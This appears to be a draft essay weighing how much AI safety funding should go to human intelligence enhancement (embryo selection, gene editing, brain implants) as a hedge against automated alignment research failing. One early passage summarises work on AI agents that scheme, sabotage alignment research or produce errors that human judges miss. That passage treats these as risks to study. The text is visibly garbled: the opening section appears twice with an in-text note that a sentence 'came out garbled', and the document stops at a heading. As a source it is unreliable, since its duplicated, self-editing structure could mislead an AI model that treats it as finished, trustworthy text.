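# How much of an AI safety budget to spend on human intelligence enhancement

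## The decision and what is being insured against

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intentions and values. AI companies, governments and philanthropic foundations fund research on it, mostly because they worry about systems more capable than today's. The leading companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed humans across cognitive work, and then superintelligence, which would outdo the best humans at everything. If such a system worked against human interests, people might not get a second chance to correct it.

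Human intelligence enhancement (or just enhancement) means raising human intelligence by biological or neurotechnological means. Many sources call it human intelligence amplification (HIA). Some people who worry about an AI catastrophe want to spend AI safety money on it. They argue that alignment may be too hard for today's researchers, and that nobody yet knows whether people can trust AI systems to do the research, which is the usual proposal. Smarter humans would be another way to get the research done.

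Enhancement will probably take decades to produce benefits, so a funder has to commit money long before finding out whether anyone will need the insurance. The funder must decide what share of a safety budget, if any, to commit despite that uncertainty.

### The plan that enhancement would back up

AI-assisted alignment, or automated alignment, is the plan to have AI systems do much of the research needed to make more powerful AI safe. Fortune (2026) describes the hope that these systems might come up with safety strategies humans have not thought of. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, and adds that such a system could equally be an automated alignment researcher.

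*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, sketches how the plan might run. Developers first build AI agents that can do experimental alignment work, and confirm that these agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The agents then help gather evidence that the next, slightly more capable generation is not scheming either. That generation does the same for the one after it, and so on up to superintelligence, with humans handing over more of the work at each step. The hope is that the gap between neighbouring generations stays small enough for each to handle the research its successor requires.

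There is evidence that some of this works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small AI models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth). Groups of five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and building on one another's results. They found methods that reduced all ten faults, and the gains carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The team also paid 28 experienced human researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect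 score, while the human proposals closed 20% on average.

That comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, as Chen and colleagues point out. But the agents cost about $4 an hour in computing, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so they can be useful even if they wouldn't outperform humans in a fair comparison.

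The bigger limitation is that Chen and colleagues picked faults that already have benchmarks, so the agents could use a score to check whether a fix had worked. Much of alignment research has no such score. Bowkis and colleagues describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding what laboratory tests imply about a much more powerful system. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each of which suggests that its successor is safe. The papers would be strong evidence if they were independent, but if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption about how AI models work, they are closer to one paper's worth of evidence, and a reviewer who misses that assumption will be far too confident.

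Bowkis and colleagues list three ways for the plan to fail:

- The first agents are scheming after all, and they sabotage the research.
- Humans and agents together find no solution, and know that they have found none.
- The research looks convincing but contains errors that nobody catches, so developers release a dangerous system in the belief that it is safe.

Most of the paper concerns undetected errors, which could make the plan fail even if no agent sabotages anything. Training rewards AI research that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be the kind those judges miss. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment the experiment that exposes the mistake may be the release of the dangerous system.

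Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are more pessimistic still. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and that humans could not check its answer. The first claim seems weaker to me, since AI agents already beat human proposals on narrow alignment tasks without posing that kind of danger.

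That last sentence came out garbled, so the complete section below replaces the draft above.

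## The decision and what is being insured against

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intentions and values. AI companies, governments and philanthropic foundations pay for research on it, mostly because they worry about systems more capable than today's. The leading companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed humans across cognitive work, and then superintelligence, which would outperform the best humans at everything. If such a system worked against human interests, people might not get a second chance to correct it.

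Human intelligence enhancement, or just enhancement, means using biology or neurotechnology to make people more intelligent. Many sources call it human intelligence amplification (HIA). Some people who worry about an AI catastrophe want to spend AI safety money on it. They argue that alignment may be too hard for today's researchers. The usual proposal is to have AI systems do the research, but in their view nobody yet knows whether people can trust AI systems with that job. Smarter humans would be another way to get it done.

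Human intelligence enhancement will probably take decades to produce benefits. A funder therefore has to decide what share of a safety budget, if any, to spend on it long before finding out whether anyone will need the insurance.

### The plan that enhancement would back up

AI-assisted alignment, or automated alignment, is the plan to have AI systems do much of the research needed to make more powerful AI safe. The hope is that AI systems might come up with safety strategies that humans have not thought of (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, and adds that such a system could equally be an automated alignment researcher.

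*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, sketches how the plan might run. Developers first build AI agents that can do experimental alignment work, and confirm that these agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The agents then help gather evidence that the next, slightly more capable generation is not scheming either. Each generation does the same for its successor, up to superintelligence, with humans handing over more of the work at each step. The hope is that the gap between neighbouring generations stays small enough for each to handle the research its successor requires.

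There is evidence that some of this works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in small AI models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth). Five agents at a time read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. They found methods that reduced all ten faults, and the gains carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while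 the human proposals closed 20% on average.

That comparison is biased in the agents' favor because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, as Chen and colleagues point out. But the agents cost about $4 an hour in computing, against $150 for a human researcher, and at that price they can be useful without outperforming humans in a fair comparison.

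The bigger limitation is that Chen and colleagues picked faults that already have benchmarks, so the agents could check each fix against a score. Much of alignment research has no such score. Bowkis and colleagues describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. One such task is deciding what laboratory tests imply about a much more powerful system. Suppose an agent writes ten papers that each suggest its successor is safe. The papers would be strong evidence if they were independent, but if all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption about how AI models work, they provide closer to one paper's worth of evidence, and a reviewer who misses the shared assumption will be far too confident.

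Bowkis and colleagues list three ways for the plan to fail:

- The first agents are scheming after all, and they sabotage the research.
- Humans and agents together find no solution, and know that they have found none.
- The research looks convincing but contains errors that nobody catches, so developers release a dangerous system in the belief that it is safe.

Most of the paper concerns undetected errors, which could make the plan fail even if no agent sabotages anything. Training rewards AI research that human judges approve of, so the surviving mistakes will tend to be the kind those judges miss. In most sciences later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment a mistake may come to light only when the dangerous system is released.

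Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are even more pessimistic. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and that humans would have no way to check its answer. Chen's agents beat human proposals without posing that danger, but they could measure their progress against benchmarks, and Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with problems that have none.

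AI could succeed at some kinds of alignment work and fail at others. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the work into running experiments, conceptual work on what to aim for and how to measure it, and making particular systems more aligned. Current AI is best suited to running experiments. A funder who buys human intelligence enhancement as insurance is mostly insuring against AI failing at the conceptual work.

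People inside the AI companies consider that failure plausible. OpenAI concedes that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models seem pretty well aligned, but that he remains very worried about future ones.

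### Who proposes enhancement as the fallback

Yudkowsky is the person most associated with human intelligence enhancement as an AI safety strategy. According to the *IABIED Book Review*, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Soares published in September 2025, argues that anyone who builds superintelligence with anything like current methods will cause human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt frontier AI development, and enhancement is their leading candidate for how to use the extra time.

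*If Anyone Builds It* favors people over machines because humans come "pre-aligned", in that a smarter human would still have a human brain and human emotions. It also argues that today's researchers, like the alchemists, cannot reliably tell a real solution from an appealing one, and that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might be able to. It describes the plan as "very uncertain" to work and presents enhancement as one of several options that deserve heavy investment. A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, invites funders and biotechnology researchers to get in touch.

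Tsvi Benson-Tilsen works on this idea full time. Mother Jones (2026), in a critical article about the technology industry's interest in genetic optimisation, reports that he spent seven years at MIRI and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which advocates editing the genes of human embryos. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, written as tsvibt (2025), he credits Yudkowsky with suggesting that enhancement is a main way out once something has delayed AGI.

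Benson-Tilsen works on reprogenetics, the use of genetic selection or editing of embryos, eggs or sperm to influence a future child's traits. The alternative is adult enhancement, which would use brain implants, drugs, cell transplants or gene editing in the brain. Either way, the proposal depends on enhancement strong enough to make many people as able as today's leading scientists. Current embryo screening falls far short of that. *Mother Jones* cites a 2019 calculation in the journal *Cell* that parents choosing among five embryos could expect an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points.

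When Benson-Tilsen proposed human intelligence enhancement to effective altruists in *New cause area*, some readers objected that it would revive eugenics. Another reader accepted part of the case but called enhancement a "secondary strategy" that might merit some of the funds as a hedge.

### When the hedge pays

A hedge is something that helps when the main plan goes badly. Flood insurance is a familiar example. Cover often starts some weeks after the first payment, so a householder who waits for a forecast of heavy rain will know more about the risk but will buy too late to be covered.

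Funders usually judge such a purchase by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a house has a 1% chance each year of a flood that does $200,000 of damage, the expected loss is $2,000 a year. Many householders will pay more than that for insurance, because one ruinous year hurts them more than a hundred small premiums. A funder who only wants to make an AI catastrophe less likely has no such reason to pay extra. Reducing the risk by a percentage point is worth the same whichever scenario the reduction comes from, so enhancement has to compete with other safety work on how much risk it removes per dollar.

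The main uncertainties about what enhancement can deliver are whether AI assistance works and how much time remains before AI determines the outcome, good or bad.

| | Much time remains (decades) | Little time remains (years) |
|---|---|---|
| **AI assistance works** | Enhancement adds little to AI safety, and aligned AI could speed up the biotechnology anyway | Enhancement adds almost nothing, because AI systems finish the job first |
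| **AI assistance fails** | The hedge world: enhanced people have time to help | Enhanced people arrive too late |

The hedge is useful mainly in the bottom left cell. This is the hedge world, a future in which AI-assisted alignment fails, but no catastrophe has yet occurred and enough time remains for enhanced people to help.

The condition about catastrophe excludes many of the ways alignment could fail. If researchers get stuck and know it, they can stop and look for another route, which may be human enhancement. But if they miss a fatal error and release the system, enhanced people who would have been ready twenty years later cannot help. A funder can therefore be very pessimistic about AI-assisted alignment and still think the hedge world is unlikely.

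There might be enough time for enhancement because AI progress turns out to be slow, or because governments stop it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, does not expect slow progress. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he put the chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. If progress is that fast, the hedge world depends largely on a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this outright, and say that enhancement cannot outpace AI development if both continue at once.

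The other cells have a little value. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that rapid progress by very able humans would weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman AI, and smarter people might also write better treaties. But those benefits also need many enhanced people, so most of them come late too.

### What a funder has to estimate

A hazard rate is the chance that an event, here an AI catastrophe, happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Benson-Tilsen's essay *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) uses 5% a year as an illustration. At that rate, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 60% over ten years and 21% over thirty. Mother Jones attributes to him odds of around 20% by 2050, which equal a little under 1% a year if spread evenly from 2026. At that lower rate, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for thirty years is roughly 76%, so a hedge that takes decades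 to work is much more likely to be ready in time.

Option value is the worth of being able to expand, continue or abandon a project after learning more. The householder might pay an engineer to draw up plans for a flood wall, then wait for the river authority's decision about a dam upstream before choosing whether to build it. Marginal value is the risk reduction bought by the next dollar, rather than the average dollar. Leverage is how much good an effort does if a particular scenario occurs; enhancement could have high leverage in the hedge world and almost none elsewhere. Portfolio weight is the share of a total budget given to one line of work, so $2 million out of $100 million is a weight of 2%.

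To choose that weight, a funder needs six estimates:

1. The lead time, meaning the years between funding enhancement research and the first useful work by enhanced people. For reprogenetics it includes a childhood.
2. The probability of the hedge world, which depends on the lead time, since a slower hedge needs a longer reprieve.
3. The effect of enhanced people if they arrive in time. They might solve alignment or help keep a ban in force. Some might also go and build more dangerous AI.
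4. The value of an earlier start. Money given now may bring enhanced people forward by a few years without deciding whether they ever exist, and what counts is the risk of catastrophe in those years.
5. The cost of waiting. Better evidence about AI-assisted alignment will come, but each year spent waiting for it may delay the hedge by a year.
6. Present spending on enhancement and on other safety work, because the marginal value of a grant depends on what other funders already pay for.

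## Estimating how long enhancement takes to pay off

Money can speed up some parts of the lead time and not others, so it helps to break it into stages and add them up:

lead time = research + safety testing + legal permission + uptake + growing up + training + first useful work

Some stages overlap. For example, a campaign to change the law can start while researchers are still testing animals, in which case only the time the campaign continues after testing ends adds to the total.

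The table applies this to reprogenetics strong enough to make many people as able as today's leading scientists. The years are the author's central assumptions.

| Stage | What has to happen | Years | Can money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Someone learns to make a healthy embryo with the chosen genes | 8 | Yes, up to a point |
| Safety testing | Monkeys born this way reach adulthood in good health | 4 | A little, but monkeys have to grow up too |
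| Legal permission | At least one suitable country allows it | 2 | Sometimes, through advocacy |
| Uptake | The first parents use it, and a pregnancy follows | 1 | Hardly |
| Growing up | The children reach adulthood | 18 | No |
| Training | They learn a research field | 4 | Hardly |
| First useful work | They produce something that matters | 1 | No |

The total is 38 years. Money mostly affects the first 14, so even a funder who could eliminate them would still wait 24 years. Benson-Tilsen puts the built-in delay at 15 to 20 years or more. A reader of *New cause area* objected that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. That seems closer to the truth for anyone but a prodigy.

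Extra money speeds up even the research stage only a little. In *How to Make Superbabies*, Denecke and Korpan (2025) guess that $50 million could bring lab-made eggs forward by about a year. They were seeking investment for a gene-editing company at the time, so their estimates may be optimistic.

### Embryo selection today

Parents can already buy the simplest form of reprogenetics. A fertility clinic fertilizes several eggs, and a laboratory reads the embryos' DNA and calculates a polygenic score for each, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. The average gain in IQ is roughly

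15 × m × r ÷ √2

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, m is how many standard deviations the best embryo's polygenic score typically lies above the average, and r is the correlation between that score and IQ. The √2 accounts for siblings' polygenic scores varying less than those of unrelated people.

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) cites a polygenic score that explains just over 12% of the variation in IQ, which means its correlation with IQ is about 0.35. The highest-scoring of five embryos is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the family's mean score, so choosing it would gain about 4 IQ points, compared with 2.5 in the 2019 calculation in *Cell*. Choosing from a hundred embryos would gain only about 9 points, because the expected top score rises slowly as embryos are added. These gains are probably overestimates, since part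 of the score's accuracy comes from family circumstances that siblings share.

Embryo selection has the shortest lead time of any kind of reprogenetics, but it cannot produce strong enhancement, which would require many rounds of selection or direct changes to the embryo's DNA.

### Repeated selection

The philosopher Carl Shulman described repeated embryo selection in its present form in 2009, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki. Shulman and Nick Bostrom developed the idea in a 2014 paper. As *Superbabies putting the pieces together* explains it, a laboratory would pick the embryos with the best scores, extract their stem cells, turn those into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat the cycle. Each cycle replaces a human generation without the wait for children to grow up.

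Benson-Tilsen calculates that if repeated selection raised a child's polygenic score to 10 standard deviations above average, IQ would rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. The gain in IQ is only about a third as large because the score predicts IQ imperfectly (he rounds the 0.35 correlation down). A child of average parents would reach an IQ of about 150, as roughly one person in 2,300 does.

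Benson-Tilsen's goal is even higher: seven standard deviations above average, which by his figures is one person in a trillion. The 50-point estimate also assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up in a genome with far more favorable variants than anyone has now. That is a reasonable guess for moderate gains but much less certain for the larger gains he wants.

The main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which is called in vitro gametogenesis. Researchers reprogram blood or skin cells into stem cells that can become any type of cell, then turn those into the precursors of eggs and sperm. The precursors then have to go through meiosis, the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes, and mature. Asimov Press' *Making Eggs Without Ovaries* dates the first reliable method for making the human precursors to 2015. The share of stem cells that become precursors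 still ranges from about 1% to 40%, depending on the batch.

Progress on lab-made eggs has been slow. Katsuhiko Hayashi's team used them to produce healthy mouse pups in 2016. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) announced that the company had turned blood cells into stem cells, and those into miniature ovaries containing immature human eggs. Conception has not yet grown the eggs to maturity.

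Research on sperm is at a similar stage. Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution to male* (2026) describes how University of Pennsylvania researchers turned human skin or blood cells into early-stage sperm cells. They mixed human precursor cells with supporting cells from developing mouse testes and transplanted the mixture into live mice. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* reports that some of the cells began meiosis, but none matured.

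The Chinese article *Growing sperm in the laboratory* (Wen, 2026) adds that the cells spent six months in the mice. The same thing happened with macaque cells. Kotaro Sasaki, who led the work, suspects that mouse tissue cannot fully support human cells, and hopes to use macaques to test whether the early sperm cells function. Coauthor Eoin Whelan says clinical use is a long way off. Some companies appear to be moving sooner. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) examines claims of lab-made human sperm and the remaining safety problems.

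Two other results bear on the timeline:

- A Harvard team was the first to watch live human cells begin meiosis outside the body, according to the Wyss Institute's *Recapitulating egg and sperm development in the dish*. The cells got about two-thirds of the way through, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *George Church's lab gets closer to creating human eggs in a dish* notes. Benson-Tilsen thinks that if researchers could trigger meiosis in cells that keep growing in a dish, they could select among those cells and skip the embryos. He estimates that this would take a few months and very roughly $100,000 per genome.
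- Paula Amato and colleagues replaced the nucleus of a human egg with one from a skin cell, aiming to make an egg with the skin donor's genes (Science News' *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells* describes the method). Amander Clark, a developmental biologist, doubted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists made functional human eggs with skin cells in proof of concept* that the process is compatible with human development. It also uses up a natural egg each time, which would make many rounds of selection difficult.

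Forecasts of the first baby born from stem-cell eggs or sperm are older than most of these results. The *Iterated embryo selection* entry gives a median forecast of the mid-2030s, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. That baby would come from one round of fertility treatment. Repeated selection is harder because each round could fail.

One worry is the cells' epigenetic state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Natural eggs and sperm carry marks that an embryo needs to develop normally, and cells that have spent months in a dish may lack them. Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck for reprogenetics. The central case allows eight years of research to solve it, which would be fast compared with the decade between Hayashi's mice and Conception's immature human eggs.

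### Chromosome selection and gene editing

Chromosome selection could avoid much of that problem because chromosomes from natural sperm already carry the right epigenetic marks. Researchers would choose the chromosomes with the best scores from different sperm and use tiny instruments to move them into the same egg. Denecke and Korpan think this might deliver strong enhancement in "like a couple of years" if the research is easy. They say that almost nobody has tried it, so the estimate is based more on a lack of known obstacles than on any success. They guess that a year of work costing $1–3 million would at least show whether it is feasible.

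Gene editing changes DNA directly. Older versions of CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, cut both strands of DNA and rely on the cell to repair the break. In earlier experiments by Dieter Egli's team, embryos repaired the break properly only about half the time, according to Reason's *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies* (2026). In other cases, they lost long stretches of DNA or a whole chromosome.

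In June 2026 Egli and colleagues reported using base editing, a more precise form of gene editing that changes a single letter of DNA, on human embryos. They did not intend the embryos for pregnancy (Dattaro, 2026, *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*).

Intelligence depends on thousands of genes, whereas changing one gene can prevent some inherited diseases. In *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, Denecke and Korpan (2023) estimate that between 10,000 and 24,000 variants affect intelligence, each by about 0.2 IQ points on average. In 2025 they estimated that the best methods could make about ten cumulative edits in a stem cell. Ten average edits would add 2 points, and a hundred would add 20. Researchers can pick variants with larger effects, but they often cannot tell which of several neighboring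 variants causes the effect.

The next step is turning an edited stem cell into an embryo. Denecke and Korpan prefer to do this with super-SOX, a modified protein that Sergiy Velychko developed at a Max Planck Institute. It produces stem cells that resemble those of a very early embryo. Researchers inject these cells into a donor embryo, which supplies the placenta. In mice, one line of these cells led to live births 90% of the time. Monkey studies would come next, but as of early 2025 Velychko was still looking for the $4 million that the first primate study would cost. One supporter guessed in early 2026 that primate testing would start in the late 2020s.

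*Designer Babies* (Berry, 2025) suggests two other routes if super-SOX fails: transferring the edited cell's nucleus into an egg, as in cloning, or assembling a synthetic embryo from stem cells. Denecke and Korpan consider cloning too unsafe for people at present, because many cloned animals have birth defects.

Benson-Tilsen argues that reprogenetics probably needs no end-to-end test of whether it raises intelligence, because billions of living people already show which variants go with higher intelligence. This argument is strong for gains inside the normal range but less convincing for children whose combination of variants has never existed before. If parents or regulators insist on seeing how a first small group turns out, the first enhanced researchers might arrive on schedule, but the large numbers the proposal needs could come 10 or 20 years later.

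### Laws and public acceptance

Legal permission is the hardest stage to estimate. In the United States, a clause attached to the annual spending bill stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications for heritable gene editing. Congress could drop the clause in any year, but the FDA would still have to approve the procedure. A separate rule bars federal funding for the research. Denecke and Korpan suspect the FDA lacks authority over editing done as part of fertility treatment, but nobody has tested this in court.

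Other countries are more permissive. Denecke and Korpan count more than a dozen with no law against heritable editing, and list Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates as allowing it in some circumstances. Those exceptions are mostly for health, so they would help a company show that editing is safe but would not let it edit for intelligence. But in 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and two allied organizations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

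A ten-year moratorium might add less than ten years, because researchers could spend most of that time on laboratory and animal work, which takes 12 years in the central case anyway. A permanent ban in every country with the necessary expertise would be much worse for the hedge. Selection may escape these laws because it involves no editing, although regulators could treat repeated selection or chromosome selection the same way as editing.

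In the surveys that *Iterated embryo selection* cites, only 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Approval of in vitro fertilization was also low before the first such baby was born in 1978, and rose sharply afterwards. Benson-Tilsen expects demand to come mainly from parents who want to prevent disease, since much the same technology would serve for preventing disease and raising intelligence. That demand could speed up both research and uptake.

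### Adult enhancement

Adult enhancement is attractive when time is short because it doesn't require waiting for children to grow up. It could also start with people who already work on alignment. However, the three adult methods that get the most attention all have serious technical problems.

**Brain interfaces.** Benson-Tilsen doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would help much with difficult thinking, because nobody knows how to write software that makes good use of a thinking brain's signals. He is more interested in connecting distant parts of one brain to each other. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a major effect would probably require more than a million.

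Electrodes also tend to kill neurons where they go in, and Benson-Tilsen's *Prosthetic connectivity* (2022) warns that the damage could add up over millions of connections. The brain may also already have as many connections as it can use. Linking two people's brains might need around a hundred times fewer connections, and Benson-Tilsen expects that to be feasible soon. But it is unclear whether two linked people would be much better at solving hard problems.

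Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink will increase production of brain implants in 2026 (Olson 2026, *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*). More implants would provide experience with the surgery and attract investment, but they would not by themselves increase the number of connections per brain.

**Brain gene editing.** Denecke and Korpan's 2023 plan is to package gene editors in tiny bubbles of fat, inject them into the blood and get them into most of the brain's cells. They estimate how much of the benefit would survive:

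- 50% of the intended edits succeed in an average cell.
- 50% of the effect remains, because some genes matter only while the brain is developing.
- 90% of the variants are within reach of the editing tools.
- 98% of them are safe to edit.
- 95% of the benefit is left after subtracting the harm from unintended edits.

Multiplied together, these factors mean that edits in an adult would have 21% of the effect they would have in an embryo. With the data available in 2023, edits that would add about 30 IQ points in an embryo would add about 6 in an adult. Denecke and Korpan argue that genetic and test data from 3 million people, along with 2,500 edits, could raise the adult gain above 100 points.

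The second assumption is the most doubtful. One reviewer of the proposal thought adult editing might achieve only 1–20% of the effect because of the role of brain development. If the right figure is 10% instead of 50%, a 100-point gain becomes a 20-point gain. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points.

Denecke and Korpan gave themselves a 10% chance of having something ready for human testing within five years, by the end of 2028. Their plan starts with cells in a dish, then moves to mice, cows, chimpanzees and people with a brain disease before enhancement. A commenter on their proposal thought that proving the concept in mice alone would take 10 to 20 years and perhaps $5–10 million, and that extra funding would speed this up only to a point. By 2025 Denecke and Korpan were promoting edited embryos.

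Methods for delivering gene editors into the body are improving. NIH (2026) announced a CRISPR editor small enough to fit inside the viruses commonly used to carry gene therapies. Reverse Rett's *A Single Shot That Rewrites the Code* (2026) reports that a treatment that edits a gene inside the body succeeded in a large trial against a swelling disorder. But that treatment switches off one gene outside the brain, so its success doesn't show that hundreds of genes can be edited across the brain.

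**Cell transplants.** Surgeons would add more than 100 million lab-grown neurons to a healthy brain. Small experiments have tried similar transplants to repair brain damage. Researchers do not yet know how to grow high-quality neurons or get them to connect usefully. A former researcher in this area, commenting on the *Overview*, warned that badly connected neurons cause more trouble than missing ones.

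### Would adult methods be faster?

Benson-Tilsen says he would switch to adult enhancement if he thought strong versions could arrive within a couple of decades. His main doubt is about how researchers would learn what works.

Researchers studying reprogenetics can compare the genes and test scores of large numbers of living people. No such dataset exists for brain implants or cell transplants. A researcher who tries either on a volunteer may wait a year for a single result, and practice at taking the tests could distort it. The volunteer might also need years to develop new ways of thinking before any gain shows up. Animal experiments can help establish safety, but no test of animal intelligence reliably predicts what a method would do for people.

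The experiments therefore have to run one after another, with months or years between them. Running many in parallel would help, but it would take a lot of money, and adult enhancement has no source of funding like the parents who will pay for healthier children. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* adds that it is hard to find good reason to believe that a method raises general intelligence at all.

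People who favor adult methods have some good replies. The former researcher who commented on the *Overview* thinks that germline engineering (heritable changes to embryos, eggs or sperm) could do a lot but that there is not enough time for even one generation, and sees much more potential in brain interfaces than Benson-Tilsen does. Human experiments with interfaces have so far aimed to restore movement or the senses, so they provide little evidence about what implants in brain areas involved in reasoning would do. Their record is therefore a poor reason to dismiss interfaces, but the size of the possible gain is still unknown.

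Another advocate favors drugs and other treatments that act on brain cells, partly because they might face fewer regulatory and ethical obstacles than gene editing, but admits that there are no robust estimates of how much they would raise IQ.

Training time also affects the estimate. In the discussion of the *Overview*, one participant guessed that an adult who suddenly became much smarter might still need about ten years to master a new field. An alignment researcher who stayed in the same field would need less time.

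Benson-Tilsen seems right that adult methods are less likely to produce strong enhancement. It is less clear that they would be slower if they did work, since nobody would have to wait 18 years for a child to grow up. A funder who thinks there are only 20 years left should prefer a small chance that an adult method works to a good chance that a child is ready in 38 years. But a funder who expects a long halt to AI development should lean towards the method that is more likely to work, even if it takes 38 years.

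### How much AI could speed up the laboratory

One reader of the *Overview* suggested leaving the whole problem to a near-future advanced AI, which might greatly shorten the work. AI can already help analyze genetic data, design proteins and plan experiments. But the AI agents that found alignment fixes within 48 hours ran their experiments on computers. A biologist working with sperm cells that take six months to develop has to wait for the result, however quickly an AI proposes the next experiment.

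Little direct evidence exists on how large the speed-up would be. Contrary Research's *Retro Biosciences* profiles a biotechnology company that works with OpenAI on treatments for aging. The company started in 2021 and began its first human trial in December 2025. Four years is quick, but the profile does not show how much of that speed came from AI, and a first trial is far from an approved treatment.

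If AI made the research stage three times as fast and changed nothing else, research for repeated selection would take a little under 3 years instead of 8, and the lead time would fall from 38 years to about 33. Even if research took no time, the lead time would be 30 years.

Adult gene editing gains more from faster research. Its central estimate is also 30 years, with 15 for research up to a proof of concept in mice, 10 for larger animals and human trials, and 5 for recovery and training. Tripling the speed of the research stage would cut the total to 20 years. So the more a funder expects AI to accelerate biology, the stronger the case for adult methods. The same progress in AI could also bring a catastrophe closer, unless governments halt the most dangerous AI work and let biologists keep the tools they already have.

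### Lead times by method

The estimates below give the time from December 2026 until enhanced people first do useful work. For reprogenetics, this is the number of years until the first birth plus the child's age at first useful work. That age is 15 in the low case (Benson-Tilsen's minimum), 23 in the central case (within the commenter's range of 20 to 25) and 28 in the high case (the author's assumption). The central estimates for adult methods assume that the method works.

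| Method | Low | Central | High | Basis for the other years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection today (small gains only) | 16 | 24 | 30 | One to two years until birth: author's assumption |
| Chromosome selection | 18 | 35 | 58 | Low: Denecke and Korpan's "couple of years", plus a year for pregnancy. Central (12 years until birth) and high (30): author's assumptions |
| Repeated selection with lab-made eggs and sperm | 23 | 38 | 58 | Low: birth in about eight years, based on the mid-2030s Metaculus forecast. Central (15 years until birth) and high (30): author's assumptions |
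| Editing many genes in stem cells | 23 | 38 | 58 | All author's assumptions. Low: birth in eight years, if primate tests start in the late 2020s |
| Brain gene editing in adults | 10 | 30 | Never | Low: Denecke and Korpan's five years to human testing, plus five assumed for trials and training. Central: midpoint of the commenter's 10–20 years for mice, plus 15 assumed. High: author's assumption |
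| Brain interfaces | 10 | 25 | Never | All author's assumptions. Central: ten years for a hundredfold increase in connections, ten for trials and five for training |
| Cell transplants | 15 | 35 | Never | All author's assumptions |

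## Estimating the chance that the hedge is needed and arrives in time

The probability of the hedge world is the product of two others:

P(hedge world) = P(failure) × P(no catastrophe during the lead time, given failure)

Failure here means that AI systems do not produce a trustworthy way of making superintelligence safe, whether because the research goes wrong or because it never gets far enough. The central estimate of the lead time for reprogenetics is 38 years, so the last term is roughly the chance of reaching 2064 without a catastrophe.

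### Why the second probability depends on the first

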